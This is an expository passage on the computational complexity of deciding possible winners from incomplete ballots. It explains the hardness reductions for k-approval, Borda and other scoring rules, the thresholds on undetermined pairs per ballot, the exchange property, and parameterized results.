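The question can also be answered quickly when the points depend on one another in a simple pattern. Shachnai and colleagues study a model in which every candidate has a known position on a left–right scale, each voter prefers candidates closer to her own position, and we know only an interval that contains that position. Under k-approval, each voter approves k consecutive candidates on the scale, and as her position moves right, this block moves right one candidate at a time.

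As before, c should get a point wherever possible. If a voter's interval allows her to approve c, we can move her position towards c until the block includes c. Then c gains a point, and no rival gains more than one.

The rest is a scheduling problem. Shachnai and colleagues treat each candidate as an hour of the day and each voter as a job that runs for k consecutive hours. The interval sets the job's earliest start and latest finish. If a voter can approve c, we narrow these limits so that her job must cover c's hour. Then c is a possible co-winner exactly when all the jobs can run on a number of machines equal to c's score. Scheduling equal-length jobs in this way takes polynomial time.

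Shachnai and colleagues extend the result to every rule that gives points to a constant number of top places, even if the places are worth different amounts, as in the Eurovision Song Contest, which awards 12, 10, 8 and so on down to 1. But if voters and candidates have positions on two scales instead of one, such as economic and social policy, the problem is NP-complete under k-approval for every constant k of 3 or more.

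## Why is it NP-complete once each voter approves two or more candidates?

The flow network fails under 2-approval because a ballot can make one candidate's point depend on another's, but this does not rule out a different efficient algorithm. Proving the possible-winner problem NP-complete requires showing that such ballots can encode every instance of a known NP-hard problem. Betzler and Dorn did this first, starting from a problem about graphs. Xia and Conitzer later gave a more direct proof that starts from a problem in logic and uses almost complete ballots.

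### Satisfying a formula

Xia and Conitzer start from 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. A literal is a logical variable, such as x, or its negation ¬x, which is true exactly when x is false. A clause joins three literals with "or", so it is true if at least one of them is true. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, and the question is whether we can set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true.

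The formula (x or y or z) and (¬x or y or ¬z) has two clauses. If all three variables are false, the first clause is false. If x and y are false and z is true, both clauses are true, the first because of z and the second because of ¬x. Three variables have eight possible settings, so we could try them all, but each additional variable doubles that number.

Xia and Conitzer assume, without loss of generality, that no variable appears twice in the same clause. A clause that contains both x and ¬x is always true, so we can delete it. We can replace (x or x or y) with the two clauses (x or y or u) and (x or y or ¬u), where u is a new variable.

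### Turning the formula into an election

The candidates are c, one candidate for each literal, and a copy, a link and a filler for each pair of a literal and a clause. For the literal x and clause 1, we call these last three x₁, x₁′ and d₁. Xia and Conitzer also include one candidate for each clause, but these never get a point. With q variables and t clauses, there are 1 + t + 2q + 6qt candidates, which is 45 for the example.

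Candidate c gets q + t points in every completion. The complete votes give q + t − 2 points to every literal, copy and link. For c to win alone, each of these rivals can therefore gain at most one point from the partial votes, because a second would tie her with c. We call such a rival full once she has gained that point. In the example, c has five points and these rivals start with three. Fillers start with no points and can score on only one ballot each, so they cannot tie or beat c.

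There are four groups of votes:

- **Variable votes.** Each variable has one. The ballot for x puts c first, then x and ¬x in either order, then everyone else in a fixed order. Either x or ¬x must therefore take second place, and whichever does is the literal that is false.
- **Chain votes.** Each literal has one for every clause. For x and clause 1, the ballot ranks x above d₁ and x₁ above x₁′, and puts these four above everyone else. For x and clause 2, it ranks x₁′ above d₂ and x₂ above x₂′, again with these four on top. Each later ballot in the chain starts with the link from the ballot before it.
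- **Clause votes.** Each clause has one. The ballot for clause 1 puts c first, then the copies x₁, y₁ and z₁ in any order, then everyone else. One of the three copies must take second place.
- **Complete votes.** We divide the literals, copies and links into q(2t + 1) pairs, and q + t − 2 voters approve each pair.

The example has three variable votes, twelve chain votes and two clause votes, for a total of 17 partial votes. Its literals, copies and links total 30 and form 15 pairs. Three voters approve each pair, so there are 45 complete votes. Candidate c gets her five points from the three variable votes and the two clause votes.

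The translation takes polynomial time, and its output stays manageable for large formulas. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses produces 240,601 candidates, 80,500 partial votes and about 40 million complete votes, whereas the 100 variables have about 10^30 possible settings.

### One variable's chain

A chain vote has the same form as the partial votes in the earlier five-vote election, which ranked a above b and d above e and left the rest open, so its six completions again give only three feasible approval sets. For x and clause 1, these are {x, d₁}, {x, x₁} and {x₁, x₁′}.

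Suppose x is false in the example. Candidate x takes second place on the variable vote for x, which gives her a fourth point and makes her full. She can then no longer be in the top two on the chain vote for clause 1, and neither can the filler d₁, because that vote ranks x above d₁. The only possible top two is {x₁, x₁′}, so the copy and the link become full too.

On the chain vote for clause 2, the link x₁′ has the role that x had before. Because x₁′ is full, it must stay out of the top two, which also keeps d₂ out, so the voter has to approve {x₂, x₂′}. Both copies of x are now full and cannot take second place on any clause vote.

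Meanwhile ¬x has taken no points, so her first chain vote can approve ¬x and the filler e₁. The next can approve the link ¬x₁′ and the filler e₂. The copies ¬x₁ and ¬x₂ still have three points each, so either can take second place on a clause vote. The table shows the top two places on all five ballots for both settings of x.

| Ballot | If x is false | If x is true |
|---|---|---|
| Variable vote for x | c, x | c, ¬x |
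| Chain vote for x, clause 1 | x₁, x₁′ | x, d₁ |
| Chain vote for x, clause 2 | x₂, x₂′ | x₁′, d₂ |
| Chain vote for ¬x, clause 1 | ¬x, e₁ | ¬x₁, ¬x₁′ |
| Chain vote for ¬x, clause 2 | ¬x₁′, e₂ | ¬x₂, ¬x₂′ |

The formula may use x in many clauses, but a single candidate could take only one point, so each of those clauses needs its own copy of x. The links carry the choice from one copy to the next. Fillers are needed because every ballot must approve two candidates, so when x takes one place on her chain vote, a harmless candidate must take the other.

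### Why c can win exactly when the formula can be true

Suppose first that some setting of the variables makes every clause true. We complete the variable and chain votes as in the table. In each clause vote, we pick a true literal from that clause and put its copy second.

Each literal, copy and link then gets at most one point from the partial votes. A false literal scores only on her variable vote, and a true literal only on her first chain vote. A false literal's copies and links each score once, on the chain vote that introduces them. A true literal's links score on the next chain vote, if there is one, and her copies can score only on a clause vote. Every literal, copy and link therefore finishes with at most q + t − 1 points, and c is the sole winner with q + t.

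With x and y false and z true in the example, z₁ takes second place for clause 1 and ¬x₂ for clause 2. Candidate c wins with five points. Of the 30 literals, copies and links, 23 finish with four points and seven with three. Six fillers have one point each, and the remaining candidates have none.

Now suppose that c wins alone in some completion. We set the variables so that the literal in second place in each variable vote is false. We have to show that this setting makes every clause true.

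Xia and Conitzer prove by induction that all the copies of a false literal are full. Let x be false. For the base case, x is full after her variable vote, so by the argument above her first chain vote must approve x₁ and x₁′. For the induction step, suppose the chain vote for clause j approves x_j and x_j′. The link x_j′ is then full, so the next chain vote cannot approve her or the filler ranked below her. Only the next copy and the next link can then reach its top two, so it must approve both. So every copy of x scores on a chain vote.

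If a copy of x also took second place on a clause vote, it would have two points from the partial votes and would tie with c. Since c wins alone, this does not happen. The copy in second place on each clause vote therefore belongs to a true literal, so every clause contains a true literal. This completes the proof that c can win alone exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

When a literal is true, the chain does not force its copies to take points from chain votes, though in some completions they do, for example if the first chain vote approves {x, x₁}. This only uses up copies that a clause might have used, so it never helps c. The proof needs only that a false literal has no copies available for clauses.

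The 17 partial votes in the example allow 38,263,752 joint choices of approval sets, but only the eight settings of the three variables really matter. Two of these settings make a clause false. If x, y and z are all false, for example, x₁, y₁ and z₁ are all full, and whichever of them takes second place for clause 1 ties with c. A formula with three variables and three-literal clauses is unsatisfiable only if it contains all eight different clauses. The election for that formula has 159 candidates, 59 partial votes and 459 complete votes, and c is not a possible winner.

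Konczak and Lang's 2005 test would accept c for every formula, because each rival, considered alone, can get zero points from the partial votes. The flow network from the previous section would also accept c. It can give points to d₁ and x₁′ but not to x or x₁, a combination no ranking allows, so the chain no longer carries the choice to the clauses.

For the co-winner version, Xia and Conitzer give each literal, copy and link one more point from the complete votes. Each can then gain one point and tie with c, but a second point would put it ahead of her. The example needs 60 complete votes instead of 45, and the rest of the argument is the same.

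### More than two approvals

To extend the proof to 3-approval, we add one new candidate for each ballot, placing her at the top of that ballot and at the bottom of all the others. She takes one of the ballot's three approvals, so the original candidates compete for the other two exactly as before. For any constant k above 2, we add k − 2 new candidates for each ballot in the same way.

The example has 62 ballots, so 3-approval requires 62 new candidates and 5-approval requires 186. Each new candidate has one point and c has five. Each ballot needs its own new candidates, because a candidate at the top of all 62 would beat c.

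This padding adds no undetermined pairs. A variable vote has one undetermined pair, a clause vote three and a chain vote four, so the problem is NP-complete even if every vote has at most four undetermined pairs. *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information that makes Finding Possible Winners Hard* (2016) looks for the exact threshold.

The padding works only if k stays constant, or at least leaves many candidates outside the top k. Under (m − 2)-approval, each voter approves all but two candidates, whereas the ballots above put far more than two below the places in question. Betzler and Dorn's proof starts with this rule.

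### The proof from coloured graphs

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. In the Multicoloured Clique problem, every vertex has one of h colours, and the question is whether we can choose one vertex of each colour so that every two chosen vertices share an edge. This problem is NP-complete. Betzler and Dorn assume that each colour has the same number of vertices, s, that each pair of colours has the same number of edges, t, and that h is odd. It is easy to pad any graph to meet these conditions.

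The smallest interesting case has three colours, with two vertices of each colour and two edges between each pair of colours. Let the red vertices be r and R, the green ones g and G, and the blue ones b and B. Edges join r to g, R to G, g to b and G to B. If the remaining edges join b to r and B to R, the graph consists of two triangles, each of which is a solution. If they join b to R and B to r instead, the graph is a ring of six vertices and has no solution.

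Under (m − 2)-approval, each ballot gives a point to every candidate except those in the two last places. Betzler and Dorn choose the scores so that c can win only if almost every rival takes a last place on at least one partial vote. The exceptions are the dummy candidates, one for each colour, who must each take s − 1 last places. Each partial vote lists some pairs of candidates, ranks one member of each pair above the other, and ranks all unlisted candidates above the pairs. If the upper member of a pair takes one of the last places, the lower member must therefore take the other.

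Each edge has four candidates, two for each direction. For each direction, we call one the edge's candidate and the other her partner. Each vertex has one candidate for each colour other than its own. The partial votes serve four purposes.

For each ordered pair of colours, such as red to green, t − 1 identical ballots are used to choose one of the t edges between the two colours. Each ballot lists every edge's candidate above her partner, but its last places have room for only one edge's candidate. The chosen edge is the one whose candidate and partner are left without a last place on any of the t − 1 ballots.

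**Choosing vertices.** A similar group of s − 1 ballots for each colour leaves out one vertex. Further ballots then spread this choice to all the vertex's candidates, much as the chains do in Xia and Conitzer's proof. In the three-colour case, the red vertex r has candidates r₁ and r₂ and a dummy r*, and the red vertex R likewise has R₁, R₂ and R*. One ballot ranks r₁ above r* and R₁ above R*. If R₁ and R* take its last places, r is the chosen vertex. Red also has two dummies, p and p′, and each red vertex has a ballot that ranks its own dummy above p and its second candidate above p′. The dummy r* still needs a last place and can get one only on r's ballot, where p takes the other. Since p now has its last place, those on R's ballot go to R₂ and p′. R₁ and R₂ then have the last places they need, and r₁ and r₂ do not.

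**Matching edges to vertices.** For red to green, one ballot ranks each edge's candidate above the candidate that its red endpoint has for green. The chosen edge's candidate must take a last place on this ballot, so the endpoint's candidate, ranked below it, must take one too. If that endpoint is the chosen vertex r, its candidate needed a last place anyway. If it is R, its candidate already had one, so this one is wasted.

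**Matching the two directions.** For each pair of colours, one more ballot ranks the partners from one direction above the partners from the other, edge by edge. The edges chosen from red to green and from green to red both have partners that still need a last place, and they can both get one only if the two edges are the same.

The proof depends on the partial votes having exactly as many last places as the rivals need. There are (s + t)h(h − 1) + h(h − 3)/2 partial votes with two last places each, and Betzler and Dorn calculate that the rivals need twice that number in total. If any rival takes more than she needs, another gets too few and c does not win. In the three-colour case, 48 rivals each need one last place, and the 24 partial votes provide 48.

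In the ring of six, suppose we choose r, g and b. The edge from red to blue must start at r, so it is the edge between r and B. The edge from blue to red must start at b, so it is the edge between b and R. These are different edges, and the last places on the ballot that compares them can serve the partner of only one. Every other choice of vertices fails in the same way. In the graph with two triangles, r, g and b are all joined, so every match succeeds and c wins, either alone or as a co-winner, depending on how many points the complete votes give her rivals.

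To set those scores, Betzler and Dorn use blocks of m complete votes, where each vote rotates the previous ranking by one place. Every candidate occupies every place once, so a block changes nobody's score relative to c's. Swapping an approved rival with a spare candidate in last place in one of these votes lowers the rival's score by one point. Additional votes with the spare candidate in last place keep her from beating c. With enough blocks, each rival has exactly the maximum partial score that the proof requires.

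The same construction works for 2-approval if we reverse every pair and move the unlisted candidates to the bottom. A candidate can then get a point only if her partner does, and each ballot has its top two places to fill instead of its bottom two. Each rival can get one point without stopping c from winning, except the dummies, which can get s − 1, and these limits add up to the number of points the ballots must give out. For larger constant k, extra candidates who cannot threaten c fill the first k − 2 places.

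Xia and Conitzer's proof does not need such an exact count. In the 45-candidate example, the partial votes give rivals 29 points, while the literals, copies and links have room for 30 and the fillers have room for more. Xia and Conitzer's ballots also have few undetermined pairs, whereas the number in Betzler and Dorn's ballots grows with the graph. Betzler and Dorn's proof is more useful for classifying rules, because small changes adapt it to a wide range of scoring vectors. In both proofs, the number of partial votes has to grow. An earlier proof that Betzler and Dorn cite needs only two partial votes, but it lets k grow.

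### Why the Borda proof stops short

Xia and Conitzer's 2008 proof for Borda starts from the same exact-cover problem about people and three-person teams that Imber and Kimelfeld used. Each person becomes a candidate, and c can win only if a strong rival w loses points. Each team has one partial vote, which ranks its three members in consecutive places followed by another candidate d. In that vote, w can go anywhere from just above the first member to just below d.

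If w goes below d on a ballot, w loses points, but the three members of that ballot's team each move up one place. The complete votes give each person a score that allows only one such move if c is to win. For c to win, w must go below d on at least as many ballots as a cover has teams, and no person may belong to two of these ballots' teams. These teams therefore include everyone exactly once.

This argument needs every member to gain the same number of points by moving up from any of the three places, because a person can belong to several teams and be first on one ballot and third on another. The scoring vector therefore needs three equal drops in a row, followed by a fourth drop of any size so that w loses extra points by going below d. Borda meets the condition because all its drops are 1. Dorn and Betzler (2010) give the sequences 6, 5, 4, 3, 0 and 17, 14, 11, 8, 7 as other examples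 in *Towards a Dichotomy for the Possible Winner Problem in Elections Based on Scoring Rules*, the slides for a talk on their result.

A k-approval vector does not meet the condition because its scores drop only once. When w falls below place k, exactly one candidate moves into the top k and gains a point. The other members of the team also move up, but their scores do not change. Lowering w on a single ballot therefore cannot give points to a whole team. The 3-SAT proof avoids this problem by spreading one decision over a chain of ballots, none of which has to give points to more than two candidates.

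Betzler and Dorn removed the requirement that the drops be equal. They use three ballots for each team and rotate the members so that each occupies each of the three places once. All three members then gain the same total, even if the drops differ. Additional candidates ensure that w goes to the bottom on all three ballots or on none. The proof covers vectors such as (2^m, 2^(m−1), …, 0), in which each drop is half the one before, but it still needs many different scores.

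### Which scoring rules are hard

A dichotomy theorem classifies every problem in a class as easy or hard. Betzler and Dorn proved such a theorem for all pure scoring rules but one. A scoring rule is pure if inserting one score into its vector for m − 1 candidates gives its vector for m candidates. In their example, a pure rule that uses (6, 3, 0) for three candidates can use (6, 3, 3, 0) or (8, 6, 3, 0) for four, but not (6, 6, 0, 0). All the familiar rules are pure, including Borda and k-approval.

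The classification has two cases for long scoring vectors, because in a vector with x(x + 1) places the score either drops at least x times or stays the same for more than x places in a row. When the score drops many times, the three-ballot version of the team proof applies. When it stays the same over a long run, the complexity depends on how many places lie on either side of that run, as the table shows.

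| Places above the run | Places below the run | Examples | Possible-winner problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | Plurality | Polynomial time |
| None | One | Veto | Polynomial time |
| One | One | (3, 1, …, 1, 0) and (2, 1, …, 1, 0) | NP-complete |
| Two or more | Any number | 2-approval, Formula 1 scoring | NP-complete |
| Any number | Two or more | (m − 2)-approval | NP-complete |

The clique proof covers vectors with at least two places below the run and, in its reversed form, many of those with at least two above it. Betzler and Dorn handle the rest with separate reductions from the exact-cover problem. Plurality and veto are therefore the only easy cases of k-approval. The problem stays NP-complete when k grows with the number of candidates, as long as each voter leaves at least two candidates unapproved. For example, it is NP-complete when each voter approves half the candidates.

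Vectors with one place on each side of the run of equal scores combine plurality and veto, and the first score determines the weight of each. First places matter most under (10, 1, …, 1, 0), and last places matter most under (10, 9, …, 9, 0). Betzler and Dorn's reductions for these rules exploit the difference between what a candidate gains from a first place and what she loses from a last place. There is no such difference under (2, 1, …, 1, 0), the one rule they could not settle, because a first place is worth one point more than a middle place and a last place one point less.

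Baumeister and Rothe (2018) proved the problem NP-complete, a result they first announced in 2010. They start from the Hitting Set problem, which asks whether we can choose at most p elements so that each set in a given collection contains at least one of them. Each element has a candidate who needs to be ranked last on a ballot. On p of the ballots, these candidates can take last place without harming any other candidate, and the chosen elements are those whose candidates do so.

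If an element is not chosen, its candidate must take last place on a ballot where the first member of a chain would otherwise have been last. That chain member can no longer take a later first place without stopping c from winning, so another candidate must take it and then needs a last place to offset it. This repeats along the chain, with one step for each set, until every copy of the unchosen element has taken the only first place it can have if c is to win. Each set also has a ballot whose first place must go to a copy of one of its elements, and only copies of chosen elements can still take it. Candidate c can therefore win exactly when the chosen elements include at least one element of every set.

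The restriction to pure rules excludes rules that use plurality's vector for almost every number of candidates and a hard vector only for a few numbers, spaced extremely far apart. A reduction might be unable to produce a hard election of reasonable size for such a rule. By contrast, once a pure rule's vector is hard for some number of candidates, it is hard for every larger number. For example, if a pure rule uses (1, 1, 0, 0) for four candidates, any vector it uses for five has at least two ones and at least two zeros, so it can be neither plurality nor veto. Some rules that are not pure are still hard. If a rule uses easy vectors for even numbers of candidates and hard ones for odd numbers, a reduction can always produce an election with an odd number of candidates.

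Chakraborty and Kolaitis proved that the same classification holds when every voter has completely ranked some of the candidates and said nothing about the others, so plurality and veto are again the only easy pure rules. Kenig found more easy rules for partitioned ballots, but the classification there is not quite complete. Her proofs leave open a few rules with three scores, such as (2, 2, 1, …, 1, 0), in which all but a constant number of places get the middle score.

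## Which gaps in a ballot make the problem hard?

Xia and Conitzer's hardness proof needs only four undetermined pairs on a ballot. In *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information that makes Finding Possible Winners Hard*, Dey and Misra (2016) showed that, for k-approval with any constant k of 2 or more, the problem is NP-complete if ballots may have four undetermined pairs and solvable in polynomial time if no ballot has more than three. The same threshold applies when each voter approves all but a constant number of candidates, as long as that number is at least two.

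### Why the number is four

Let S and T be two feasible approval sets for the same ballot, with x in S but not in T and y in T but not in S. The ballot cannot rank x above y, because T includes y and would then have to include x. By the same argument with S, it cannot rank y above x. So x and y are an undetermined pair.

Suppose a partial vote can be completed so that the approved set is either S or T. Both sets have k members, so if S has two candidates that T lacks, T also has two that S lacks. The partial vote must leave the order undetermined between each of S's two and each of T's two, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 undetermined pairs. Sets that differ in three candidates need nine.

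If a ballot has at most three undetermined pairs, any two of its feasible sets therefore differ in a single candidate. Suppose two of these sets share k − 1 candidates, and one adds a while the other adds b. A third feasible set can differ from both in only one candidate in two ways:

- It keeps the k − 1 shared candidates and adds someone else, x. The shared candidates then have their points for certain, and the ballot gives one more point to a, b or x.
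- It includes both a and b and leaves out one of the shared candidates. In this case k + 1 candidates compete for k points, and the ballot withholds a point from one of three.

There cannot be a fourth set, because it would either differ from one of the others in two candidates, which requires four undetermined pairs, or involve four candidates who are all undetermined against one another, which requires six.

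Under 2-approval, for example, a ballot might put p first and leave x, y and z unordered in the next three places, so that its second point goes to one of the three. Another ballot might leave x, y and z unordered in the top three places, so that it gives points to two of them. A flow network can represent both ballots. The pipe into the first ballot carries one unit, the pipe into the second carries two, and each ballot has a pipe of capacity 1 to each of x, y and z. Every whole-number flow matches a completion, because any one of the three can score on the first ballot and any two on the second. As before, candidate c gets a point wherever possible, which only reduces the number of feasible sets.

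### What a fourth pair allows

With four undetermined pairs, a ballot can have one feasible set that contains a and b and another that replaces both with d and e. The undetermined pairs must then be the four that match a or b with d or e, so the ballot fixes the order of every other pair. It therefore ranks a against b and d against e, and we can name the candidates so that a is above b and d is above e.

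Every other candidate must be above all four or below all four. For instance, a candidate in both sets cannot be below a, because the set without a could not then include her. A candidate in neither set cannot be above a, because the set with a would then have to include her. The ballot therefore has k − 2 candidates at the top, then a above b and d above e, with the two pairs interleaved in any way, then everyone else. The two partial votes in the earlier five-vote election have this form, as do Xia and Conitzer's chain votes.

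As in those elections, the ballot can approve {a, b}, {a, d} or {d, e} under 2-approval, so it must approve d and e if rival a is full, and a and b if rival d is full. Xia and Conitzer's chains depend on this.

No other form of ballot with four undetermined pairs causes this trouble. Suppose a ballot ranks p, q, r and s in that order above everyone else, but leaves x undetermined against all four. Under 2-approval, p always gets a point and the other point goes to q or x. If every ballot in an election has at most four undetermined pairs and none has the form with a above b and d above e, the flow network still works. In the earlier 3-SAT example, 12 of the 17 partial votes have that form. The other five each give one point to one of two or three candidates, and an election with only such ballots would be easy.

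### Thresholds under other rules

Most other rules become hard with fewer gaps. Dey and Misra's results for scoring rules cover vectors that grow in a regular way as candidates are added, including all the familiar ones. They also studied maximin, Copeland and Bucklin, which do not use scoring vectors. Copeland's rule gives a candidate one point for each head-to-head win and a fixed value for each tie. Bucklin's rule extends the list of top places until some candidate appears on it for more than half the voters.

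| Rule | Undetermined pairs per ballot at which the problem becomes NP-complete |
|---|---|
| Scoring rules with unequal drops, such as Eurovision's | 1 |
| Copeland, if a tie is worth more than 0 and less than 1 | 1 |
| Borda | 2 |
| Copeland, if a tie is worth 0 or 1 | 2 |
| Maximin and Bucklin | 2 |
| (2, 1, 1, 0, …, 0) | 3 |
| k-approval, unless it is plurality or veto | 4 |
| (2, 1, …, 1, 0) | m − 1 |

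For three of these rules, Xia and Conitzer's ballots had needed more: eight undetermined pairs for Copeland, four for maximin and 16 for Bucklin.

A single undetermined pair per ballot is enough to make the problem hard when the drops between consecutive scores in the scoring vector differ in size. In the Eurovision vector, which starts 12, 10, 8, 7, the first drop is two points and the third is one. Dey and Misra prove hardness by reduction from a version of 3-SAT in which every literal occurs in exactly two clauses. Each variable has a ballot with its two literals in the first two places, in undetermined order, and the literal placed second counts as true. The complete votes set the scores so that a false literal ties with the given candidate c and a true literal is two points behind c.

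Each clause has a candidate who starts one point ahead of c. On three ballots, she is in third place, just above one of the clause's literals, but the order of these two is open. For c to be a co-winner, the clause's candidate must fall below the literal on at least one of these ballots, which gives her point to that literal. A false literal would beat c if it gained a point, but a true literal can gain two points, one for each clause that contains it, without beating c. So c can be a co-winner exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

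A flow network cannot represent these elections, because a variable's ballot must give its whole two-point difference to one literal, while a flow could give one point to each. If all the drops are equal, a ballot with one undetermined pair gives one unit to one of two candidates, which a flow network can represent.

Under Borda, the score drops by the same amount from each place to the next, so the problem needs a second undetermined pair per ballot to be hard. Dey and Misra prove this hardness by reducing from three-dimensional matching. Given three groups of t members each and a list of triples with one member from each group, that problem asks whether some t triples include everybody exactly once. Each triple (p, q, r) gets a ballot that puts these three candidates in consecutive places, with q above r but p undetermined against both. If p falls from the first of the three places to the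 last, p loses two points, and q and r gain one each.

The complete votes set the scores so that each p must lose two points and each q and r can gain at most one. On each ballot q is above r, so p cannot lose any points without q gaining one. There are t q's, which can gain at most t points in total, so the p's can fall on at most t ballots. There are also t p's, and each must fall at least once, so each falls on exactly one ballot and loses both points there. No q or r can gain twice, so the triples on these t ballots include every p, q and r exactly once.

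Under (2, 1, 1, 0, …, 0), the two drops are one place further apart, so the same argument works with an extra candidate between q and r. Candidate p must pass three others to cross both drops, which is why three pairs are undetermined. Under (2, 1, …, 1, 0), the drops are at opposite ends of the ballot, so a candidate can cross both only if it is undetermined against all m − 1 others.

A k-approval vector has only one drop, from 1 to 0, so moving a single candidate any distance on a ballot changes the score of at most one other candidate. For two candidates to lose points on the same ballot, two others have to replace them, which takes four undetermined pairs. The form with a above b and d above e also needs two equal scores on each side of a drop, so it does not fit (2, 1, …, 1, 0).

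### The exchange property

When a ballot has more than four undetermined pairs, their number is a poor guide to whether the ballot makes the problem hard, because partitioned ballots can have any number of them and still be easy. A better test is whether the ballot's approvals are interchangeable.

A ballot has the exchange property if, for any two of its feasible approval sets S and T, we can replace any one candidate who is in S but not T with some candidate who is in T but not S, and the result is still feasible. By repeating this, we can turn S into T one candidate at a time, removing the candidates who are not in T in any order.

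The order of the swaps matters. On every ballot, we can move from one feasible set to another by swapping candidates one at a time, removing the unwanted ones from the bottom up and adding the new ones from the top down. On the ballot with a above b and d above e, this leads from {a, b} through {a, d} to {d, e}. If we remove a before b, however, we get {b, d} or {b, e}, and neither is feasible. This ballot therefore lacks the exchange property.

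In a partitioned ballot, the only unsettled approvals are in the group that contains the kth place, and we can swap any member of that group for any other.

Under k-approval, the exchange property holds only for ballots that give out points the same way a partitioned ballot does. Call a candidate open if she is in some of the ballot's feasible sets but not all. Suppose the ballot fixes an open candidate x above another open candidate y. Some feasible set includes y, and therefore x, and another leaves out x, and therefore y. We cannot remove x from the first set while y remains, so the ballot lacks the exchange property.

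If a ballot fixes no order between open candidates, every candidate it ranks above an open one is certain to get a point. The remaining points can then go to any of the open candidates, as on a partitioned ballot. The flow algorithm for partitioned ballots therefore solves every election in which all the ballots have the exchange property.

To check whether a ballot has the exchange property, we can find its open candidates with the same counts as in the necessary-winner method. The ballot has the property exactly when it fixes no order between any two of them. The ten-candidate ballot from Betzler's example does not have it under 3-approval. Candidates a and b are both open, since {a, b, d} and {e, f, g} are feasible, but the ballot ranks a above b.

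This test agrees with Dey and Misra's threshold. A ballot that lacks the exchange property has a feasible set that includes both x and y and another that includes neither, and we saw that a ballot with two such sets has at least four undetermined pairs.

### Voters who have not ranked everyone

A partial chain ranks some of the candidates completely and leaves out the others, which can then go anywhere in the ranking. Chakraborty and Kolaitis proved that the problem stays NP-complete for such ballots. Their proof for 2-approval also reduces from three-dimensional matching, and each of its partial votes leaves out only two candidates.

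Every member of the three groups becomes a candidate, and there is one extra candidate f. The partial vote for a triple (p, q, r) leaves out r and f and ranks the other candidates, with p first, q second and the rest below them in a fixed order. Since r and f could be anywhere, the voter's top two can be {p, q}, {p, r}, {p, f} or {r, f}. Candidate c is below p and q, so it never gets a point from these ballots.

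The complete votes determine how many more points each rival can take without defeating c:

- Each member of the first two groups can take one point fewer than the number of triples she belongs to.
- Each member of the third group can take one point.
- Candidate f can take t points.

Each member of the first group must therefore go unapproved on at least one of her ballots. The only feasible set without p is {r, f}, so at least t ballots must approve r and f. Since f can take only t points, exactly t ballots do. Each member of the third group can take only one point, so these t ballots have t different candidates as r. Those candidates and f can take no more points, so every other ballot must approve {p, q}. Each member of the second group must also go unapproved once, which can happen only on the t ballots that approve {r, f}. Every member of every group therefore belongs to exactly one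 of the t triples.

Conversely, if some t triples include everybody exactly once, c ties for first place when we approve {r, f} on those triples' ballots and {p, q} on the others.

Take two members in each group and the triples (p₁, q₁, r₁), (p₁, q₂, r₁) and (p₂, q₂, r₂). The first and third triples together include everybody once. If their ballots approve {r₁, f} and {r₂, f} and the second ballot approves {p₁, q₂}, c is a co-winner. If we change the first triple to (p₁, q₁, r₂), no two triples include everybody once. Candidates p₂ and q₁ each belong to only one triple, so they can take no points. The third ballot must therefore approve {r₂, f}. Since r₂ can then take no more points, the first ballot must approve {p₁, f}. This leaves p₁ and f unable to take more points, but every feasible set for the second ballot includes at least one of them, so c cannot win.

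The ballots in this proof lack the exchange property for the same reason as the ballot with a above b and d above e. Both p and q are open, but the voter ranks p above q and so cannot approve q without approving p. Each partial vote has 2m − 3 undetermined pairs, where m is the number of candidates, so the proof does not use the four-pair ballots.

For larger k, Chakraborty and Kolaitis put k − 2 other candidates above p and q. Two missing candidates can push at most two ranked ones out of the top k, so these k − 2 always keep their points and the same argument works.

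Two missing candidates are also the fewest that can make partial chains hard under k-approval. If each voter has ranked all but one candidate, her top k contains the k − 1 candidates she ranked highest, plus either the next one or the missing one. Each ballot then has only one undecided point, which goes to one of two candidates, so the problem can be solved as a network flow. For rules with a constant number of different scores, at least three, Chakraborty and Kolaitis's hardness proof works with a single missing candidate, because moving a candidate from one end of a ballot to the other can cross two drops in score.

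Chakraborty and Kolaitis also simplify the earlier classification of scoring rules, which relied on reductions from at least five NP-complete problems spread over several papers. They reduce from three-dimensional matching for every hard rule. Since partial chains are a special case of partial votes, their proofs show that the general problem is hard too.

It also matters whether the voters have all left out the same candidates, as happens when candidates join late. Each ballot is then a partial chain, but a reduction can no longer use a different missing candidate for each triple. According to Xia and Conitzer's summary, Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues found in 2010 that this case is NP-complete under k-approval if k is at least 3 and there are at least three new candidates, and takes polynomial time otherwise.

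### Easy problems without the exchange property

The exchange property is sufficient for a fast algorithm but not necessary. Shachnai and colleagues study a model in which voters and candidates have positions on a left–right scale and each voter approves k neighbouring candidates. Suppose the candidates from left to right are p, q, r and s, and we know nothing about a voter's position. Under 2-approval, she can approve {p, q}, {q, r} or {r, s}. The exchange property fails because we cannot replace q in {p, q} with r or s, neither of which is next to p. The problem is still easy, because we can treat it as scheduling jobs of equal length.

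The scheduling method works because every ballot uses the same left–right order. In the hard elections, the dependencies between candidates change from ballot to ballot. On one ballot, b might be able to score only if a does, and on the next, another candidate only if b does. A reduction can link such ballots to represent any formula or list of triples.

Even on a single scale, the method requires all votes to count equally. Shachnai and colleagues show that when votes have different weights, for example because each represents a group of voters with the same unknown opinion, the problem is NP-complete unless each voter approves at least half the candidates.

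## Does the problem stay hard when there are few voters or few candidates?

The hard elections described so far have many voters and many candidates, but real elections often have few of one or the other. A national election may have millions of voters and five candidates, while a hiring committee may have five voters and 200 applicants. Having few candidates makes the possible-winner problem under k-approval easier, but having few voters is not enough on its own.

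### Measuring difficulty by one small quantity

Parameterized complexity studies how running time depends on one chosen quantity, called the parameter, as well as on input size. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in at most f(p) × n^d steps, where p is the parameter, n is the input size, f is any computable function and d is a constant that does not depend on p. Any growth faster than polynomial then comes only from f(p). A running time of n^p is also polynomial for each fixed p, but it can be much larger because the exponent of n grows with p. With n = 1,000 and p = 10, n^p is 10^30, while 2^p × n is about a million.

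Betzler, Hemmann and Niedermeier (2009), in *A Multivariate Complexity Analysis of Determining Possible Winners Given Incomplete Votes*, note that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in u, the total number of undetermined pairs in the election. An algorithm can pick an undetermined pair, try both orders, and repeat until every ballot is complete, which produces at most 2^u completions. This does not hold for the number of undetermined pairs per ballot, because the problem is already NP-complete when that number is four.

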